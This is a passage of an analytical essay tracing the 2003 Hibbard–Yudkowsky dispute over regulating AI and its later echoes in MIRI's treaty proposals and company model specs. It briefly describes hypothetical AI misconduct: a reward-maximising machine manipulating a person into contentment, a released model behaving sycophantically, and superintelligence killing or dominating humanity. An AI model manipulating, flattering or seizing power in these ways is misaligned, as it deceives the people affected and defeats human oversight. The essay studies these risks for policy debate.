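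The AI Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. Hibbard's draft has no such ban. It would stop some of the ways his machine could raise its reward at people's expense. But the ban depends on showing harm, which would be difficult if the machine had persuaded Ruth to be content in a single room, because she would probably testify that it had not harmed her.

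## The dispute over whether regulation could work

The Singularity Institute had dismissed regulation two years before Hibbard drafted his rule. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI*, expected anything Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". He also thought regulation unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were most likely to make an AI friendly. Hibbard attacked this passage in the first point of his May 2003 critique.

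### Greed or error

Hibbard agreed that individual researchers would make the breakthroughs, and that many of them would want AI to benefit everyone. But he doubted that they would keep control of their ideas. They might publish them, sell them or develop them for an employer, and a government might seize them, as he said had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. The dangerous machines would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and the companies and governments that owned the computers would choose a reward that protected their own wealth and power. Hibbard concluded that only an elected government, with a strong public movement behind it, could make the owners build AI that served everyone.

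Yudkowsky answered the next day, in a message that Hibbard keeps on his website. Few people want to destroy the world, he wrote, and the danger is that someone will do it by accident. He argued that a company that ordered a profit-seeking superintelligence without understanding how to give a machine goals would get a machine that did something other than make it rich, and the shareholders would die along with everyone else. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who did know how to give a machine values could give it fair ones, and Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that such a person would use the skill for anything "small and mean".

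He also worried about very large computers, but only because they might let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it. He didn't think written rules would help those people, because he knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them himself. He thought simple, foolproof rules might exist, but that perhaps nobody could find them until after a superintelligence had arrived. He saw no chance of forcing Friendly AI on a builder who opposed it.

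Hibbard's own rule required a flawed design, which shows that Yudkowsky was right to worry about error. He was less convincing about greed, since someone who knows how to give a machine fair values may not want to. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI recalls that it began in 2000 by assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and that Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong. In his reply to Hibbard, he makes a similar assumption about people, that anyone clever enough to build a Friendly AI will be too decent to misuse it. But even a clever and decent engineer might have to follow an employer's orders.

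### Six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics depended on six assumptions about AI, all of them false. Hibbard replied to each on 11 May.

| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's reply |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; intelligence means understanding long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its hardware, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but important ones never stay secret for long, least of all from powerful organisations |
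| No AI will improve itself rapidly, and no "first" AI will pull ahead of the rest | He asked where this came from, since his book discusses how AIs should be trained and how they will evolve |
| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can build an AI that does anything | He never said that building safe AI is easy |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether its morality is safe | Officials already regulate nuclear designs; doing it for AI won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe |
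| Officials can understand choices about an AI's values that matter more to society than the builders' competence | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

Hibbard could fairly disown some of these, but his answer about rapid self-improvement does not address the question. If one machine could become far more capable than the rest within weeks, regulators would have no time to act, however carefully its builders had trained it.

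The nuclear comparison is only partly helpful, because inspectors knew what a safe reactor looked like but had no such experience with intelligent machines. However, Hibbard also mentioned that Americans had stopped building nuclear plants because they doubted the plants were safe. Voters can refuse a technology without understanding its design, and refusing it is much easier for officials than approving the right machine.

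The real disagreement is over the assumption about competence. Suppose that a working AI built for profit would be worth 3 to the public, a working AI built for everyone would be worth 8, and a failed one would be worth nothing. If a company has a 90 per cent chance of success and a publicly controlled project has a 60 per cent chance, the expected values are 2.7 and 4.8, so public control is better. If public control cuts the chance of success to 30 per cent, the public project's expected value falls to 2.4, which is less than the company's. Hibbard was thinking mostly about how much more a working AI would be worth if it were built for everyone. Yudkowsky thought that almost everything depended on the chance of success, and that anyone who wanted to build an AI for profit had shown that they didn't understand the problem.

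### The quarrel over democracy

The argument became angrier when it turned to voters. On 21 May, list member Samantha Atkins wrote in a message Hibbard preserved that most Americans believed in demons, couldn't find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. She thought the masses didn't deserve Hibbard's faith in them. On 29 May, Yudkowsky wrote in a passage Hibbard also kept that "there is no divine right of democracy". He thought Congress couldn't understand how little it knew, and that politicians backed by indignant voters lacked the humility to survive a confrontation with superintelligence. He cited Hibbard's new draft rule as an example of the fatal mistakes democracy would produce.

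Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute. He compared its members to Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people cause misery when they gain power.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard were partly answering different questions. As Yudkowsky said, a vote can't make a bad design work, but it may still matter who has the right to make a decision that affects everyone. Hibbard also wanted public consent for a practical reason, which was that people resist changes that others force on them. If an AI grew quickly while governments still functioned, a frightened public might push those governments into a "national security war over AI".

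Yudkowsky added that he wasn't inclined to pass regulations, but that if he were, he would prohibit Hibbard's design as "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would make AI safe by eliminating intelligence. This was an overstatement, because chatbots have since learned most of what they know by predicting text. Yudkowsky's hypothetical ban would have been a better law than Hibbard's draft, at least for the 2001 design. But the ban is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that no written rule could help, since it would have stopped even a builder who didn't understand the danger.

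Three years later, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If it didn't, he wanted to know how anyone but a government would make other builders use its design. This was the weak point in the institute's position, because competitors could ignore even a perfect theory of Friendly AI. In his 2005 critique of CEV, Hibbard had already complained that the theory came with advice to stay out of politics.

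### How fast machines would improve

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher behind Novamente, suggested on 23 May 2003 that the two sides were imagining AI advancing at different speeds. In a hard takeoff, a machine goes from early intelligence to superintelligence too fast for institutions to respond. In a soft takeoff, the rise is slow enough for them to act. Goertzel thought regulation and peer review could be useful in a soft takeoff, which was what Hibbard had in mind, while much of the institute's advice suited a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he didn't find very reassuring.

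Different expectations about how fast AI would improve itself explain much of the dispute. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that if AI couldn't improve itself rapidly, he, Yudkowsky, might dismiss it as ordinary politics. But speed doesn't explain everything. Inspectors would still have to tell a safe design from an unsafe one in a slow takeoff, and somebody would still have chosen the machine's goals before a fast one.

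Hibbard replied on 26 May that intelligence would eventually rise very fast, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines, which might themselves be decades away. He thought no current research was solving the grounding problem, which is how to connect words to experience. He wrote that a machine couldn't reason intelligently about horses unless it connected the word with how horses look, sound, smell and feel. He also expected a superintelligence to need long experience to develop good judgement. Language models have since learned to reason about horses mainly from text, so his argument about grounding was wrong, though his guess of decades was reasonable.

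His plan for regulation depended on this slow rise. He thought regulation would do harm while AI was still primitive, and he admitted that it would come too late if superintelligence arrived before the public could react. Lawmakers would have to act in between. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) explain why lawmakers might misjudge how long they had. A takeoff could be soft for ten years and then turn hard. If people still do half the work of AI research, it can go at most twice as fast as before, however quick the machines are at the other half, but if people do only 1 per cent, it can go up to 100 times as fast. Legislators who had seen the pace of research double might reasonably but wrongly think they had plenty of time.

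In his message of 26 May, Hibbard also answered the list's other objections. Some members feared that regulation would hold back law-abiding projects and let an outlaw finish first. Hibbard thought it would hold outlaws back more, since they would have to hide their computers and designers, while the government could pay for a safe project on the scale of its $400 billion defence budget. This argument has held up fairly well, because the most advanced models have needed enormous data centres. It is a weaker answer to someone who expects a single clever idea to let a small group overtake everyone. Hibbard conceded that an outlaw might use AI to attack the world with self-replicating machines, but he judged this a smaller risk than leaving AI unregulated, which he thought almost certain to produce unsafe AI.

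Hibbard called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem". He hoped that dictatorships would keep disappearing, that democracies would learn to cooperate, and that their greater wealth would let them build a safe superintelligence first. This now looks too optimistic, since the two countries furthest ahead in AI are the United States and China.

Some critics thought officials were too stupid to understand a design. Hibbard replied that government employees had worked on the atomic bomb and were finding cures for diseases. He added that if some brilliant designers refused to work with regulators, others just as brilliant would cooperate. When machines became too complex for any human to inspect, he would rely on existing safe AIs to design new ones and check each other's work. This plan depends heavily on the first machine the inspectors approve. If that machine had the error Hibbard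 later found in his own design, the machines checking its successors might have it too.

### Later assessments

Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute by 2012, was much more willing to discuss politics than Yudkowsky had been. In their dialogue, Muehlhauser and Hibbard agreed that the technical and political problems were both serious. Hibbard worried more about a machine that learned its rich and powerful owners' values perfectly and dominated everyone else for them than about one that killed everyone because it couldn't learn human values. Muehlhauser was just as worried about altruistic builders who didn't take unintended consequences seriously.

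Hibbard argued that the institute would need politics even if the technical problem was the harder one. The institute wanted safety research to advance faster than AI's abilities. He thought this would take intense political effort around the world, and that governments would still have to make developers build safe AI once somebody knew how. He compared this to finance, where limits on debt would prevent many crises but politicians find them hard to impose.

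Hibbard thought nobody could slow AI down, because businesses, investors, politicians, armies and medical researchers all wanted more capable machines. Muehlhauser thought it would be very difficult but suggested two ways to try. The institute could persuade a few leading researchers to stop for reasons of conscience, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat had when he left the Manhattan Project. Or governments could treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though this might start an arms race. Muehlhauser doubted that the public could make wise decisions about something so complex, but he thought experts might do no better. Hibbard pointed to the successes of the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements.

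One reader of the dialogue tried to compare the two dangers with numbers. The reader imagined a small club building an AI that spends only 0.001 per cent of its resources on what the rest of humanity cares about, and thought this would be 100,000 times worse than an AI that served everyone, but still far better than extinction. The comparison assumes that the club cares about outsiders at all, and that outsiders would miss a share of resources most, though they might miss their freedom more.

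Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Hibbard's call for international regulation but say that he "does not go into much detail". That is a fair description of the 2005 essay they cite, but Hibbard's 2003 draft includes a numerical limit and a plan for enforcing it. The most detailed proposal they found was Wilson's, for a treaty requiring states to regulate or temporarily ban dangerous research once a body of experts agrees that there is reasonable concern.

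Sotala and Yampolskiy also list many reasons why regulation might fail. Nobody has found a clear line between ordinary software and general intelligence, and one uncooperative country could defeat the whole effort. Developers who thought the rules silly might follow their wording but ignore their purpose. Governments might wait for a shock that convinces the public, like the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and then find that negotiating a treaty takes longer than finishing the research. Even so, they were "generally supportive of regulation" because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. Sotala worked at MIRI, so by then at least one of its researchers had moved far from the institute's 2003 position.

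Hibbard gave politics a chapter of its own in his 2014 book. By then he could show in one line of mathematics what worried him:

U = Σ<sub>d</sub> c(d) · u<sub>d</sub>

- u<sub>d</sub> is how highly person d rates a possible future.
- c(d) is the weight that the machine gives to that person, and all the weights add up to 1.

A machine that serves everyone gives each person the same weight. A company could build an otherwise identical machine that weights people by how many of the company's shares they own. People who own none would have a weight of zero. The machine might understand their values perfectly well, but it would look after them only if the shareholders wanted it to. Better research on how machines learn values wouldn't help people without shares, and might make the company's machine more effective.

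Hibbard expected several forces to push builders this way. Robot soldiers could let a few people seize power without persuading any citizens to fight for them. Rich people could buy better minds, use them to get richer, and then buy better ones still. He proposed that the law treat the designers and managers of advanced AI as agents of all humanity, as a lawyer is the agent of a client, and require them to make their work and test results public. This would help outsiders find both greed and error, but it would also give the design of a powerful machine to people who want to build one with different weights.

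### Who sets an AI's values now

Hibbard's prediction about who would choose has largely come true. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a "constitution" for its Claude models. Employees write these documents, and the companies train their models to follow them. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help draft a constitution, but only for an experimental model.

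The documents are more public-spirited than Hibbard feared. Neither company tells its models simply to maximise profit, and publishing the texts provides some of the openness he wanted. But the companies can revise them without asking voters, and commercial pressure can influence the training data and rewards, where an outsider is less likely to see it. An inspector could look up the weight Hibbard's equation gives Ruth, but a chatbot has no list showing how much each person counts.

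Yudkowsky's fear of error also applies here, because writing a value down doesn't ensure that the model has it. OpenAI's guidance already discouraged flattery when the company released its flattering version of GPT-4o. In his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky attacks Elon Musk's plan for Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI. He says that Musk intends to build a superintelligence that values truth, and expects it to keep humans alive because they are useful for producing truths. Yudkowsky objects that the machine wouldn't do what Musk expects, while Hibbard could object that one rich man is choosing a goal for a machine that will affect everybody.

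### Yudkowsky turns to the law

In the same 2026 essay, Yudkowsky demands a worldwide law against making AI much more capable. He had already called for an international halt in *Time* magazine in 2023, the year MIRI made policy its main concern. According to its strategy update, MIRI made the change because it had lost hope that researchers would solve the technical problem in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. At one US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

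Yudkowsky's opinion of politicians has risen since 2003. He says he told the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from another country. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He writes that politicians are sometimes "a lot more sensible" than the libertarian literature he once read led him to believe.

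His view of what individuals can achieve is now also close to Hibbard's. In 2003 he told Hibbard that he wasn't for sale and could control only his own choices. He now argues that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the lab down, Google would replace him, and if Google stopped its research, the researchers would join other companies. A well-meaning leader at one company therefore can't stop the race, but a law covering all the companies might.

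He still thinks the main danger is that a machine with the wrong goals could kill everyone. The full version of MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives this as the main reason for the halt. It acknowledges that AI could also help a few people seize extreme power, but treats that as a catastrophe humanity would probably survive.

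Under the halt described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign an agreement first, and other countries would join later. Inspectors would monitor any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and the agreement would prohibit runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup>. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored building. That is about 16 times the limit in Hibbard's draft. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 of these chips would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the prohibition threshold.

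Much of the enforcement MIRI proposes resembles Hibbard's. MIRI wants to track chips from the few factories that make them, protect whistleblowers and borrow methods from nuclear inspection. It goes further than he did by restricting research into more efficient training, and by allowing military strikes on illegal projects as a last resort. Its inspectors would measure computing power and check what the chips were doing, but wouldn't have to judge what a machine values. Yudkowsky's old objection that officials can't read a machine's morality from its design therefore has much less force against a halt than against Hibbard's rule.

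In 2003 Hibbard called prohibition technically impossible because it would mean stopping technological progress everywhere. His own enforcement plan weakens that claim, since governments that could track chips well enough to find every machine without a happiness reward could also find machines that were too large. The political objection is stronger, because a halt would require countries to give up wealth and military advantage that they would keep under Hibbard's rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of MIRI's proposal, think the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they accept that the political will doesn't exist. They also warn that progress in AI could make the agreement less effective.

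MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the two governments could begin with smaller measures, such as sharing information and giving notice of large training runs. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are wary of stopping there. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies their book, they advise against steps that only preserve the option of a halt, because they doubt that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that anything short of an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

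A public movement like the one Hibbard wanted has begun to form, but much of it now wants to stop superintelligence, while he wanted to make it serve everyone. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Hibbard predicted that once machines surprised people with their intelligence, the public would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. That has happened more slowly than he expected. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, the three main federal bills on advanced AI are still proposals.

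A halt would also postpone Hibbard's question about power. Under MIRI's draft, any fundamental change to the agreement needs the consent of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. Those two governments would therefore decide when anyone could build a superintelligence, and most of the people affected by it would have no vote in either country.
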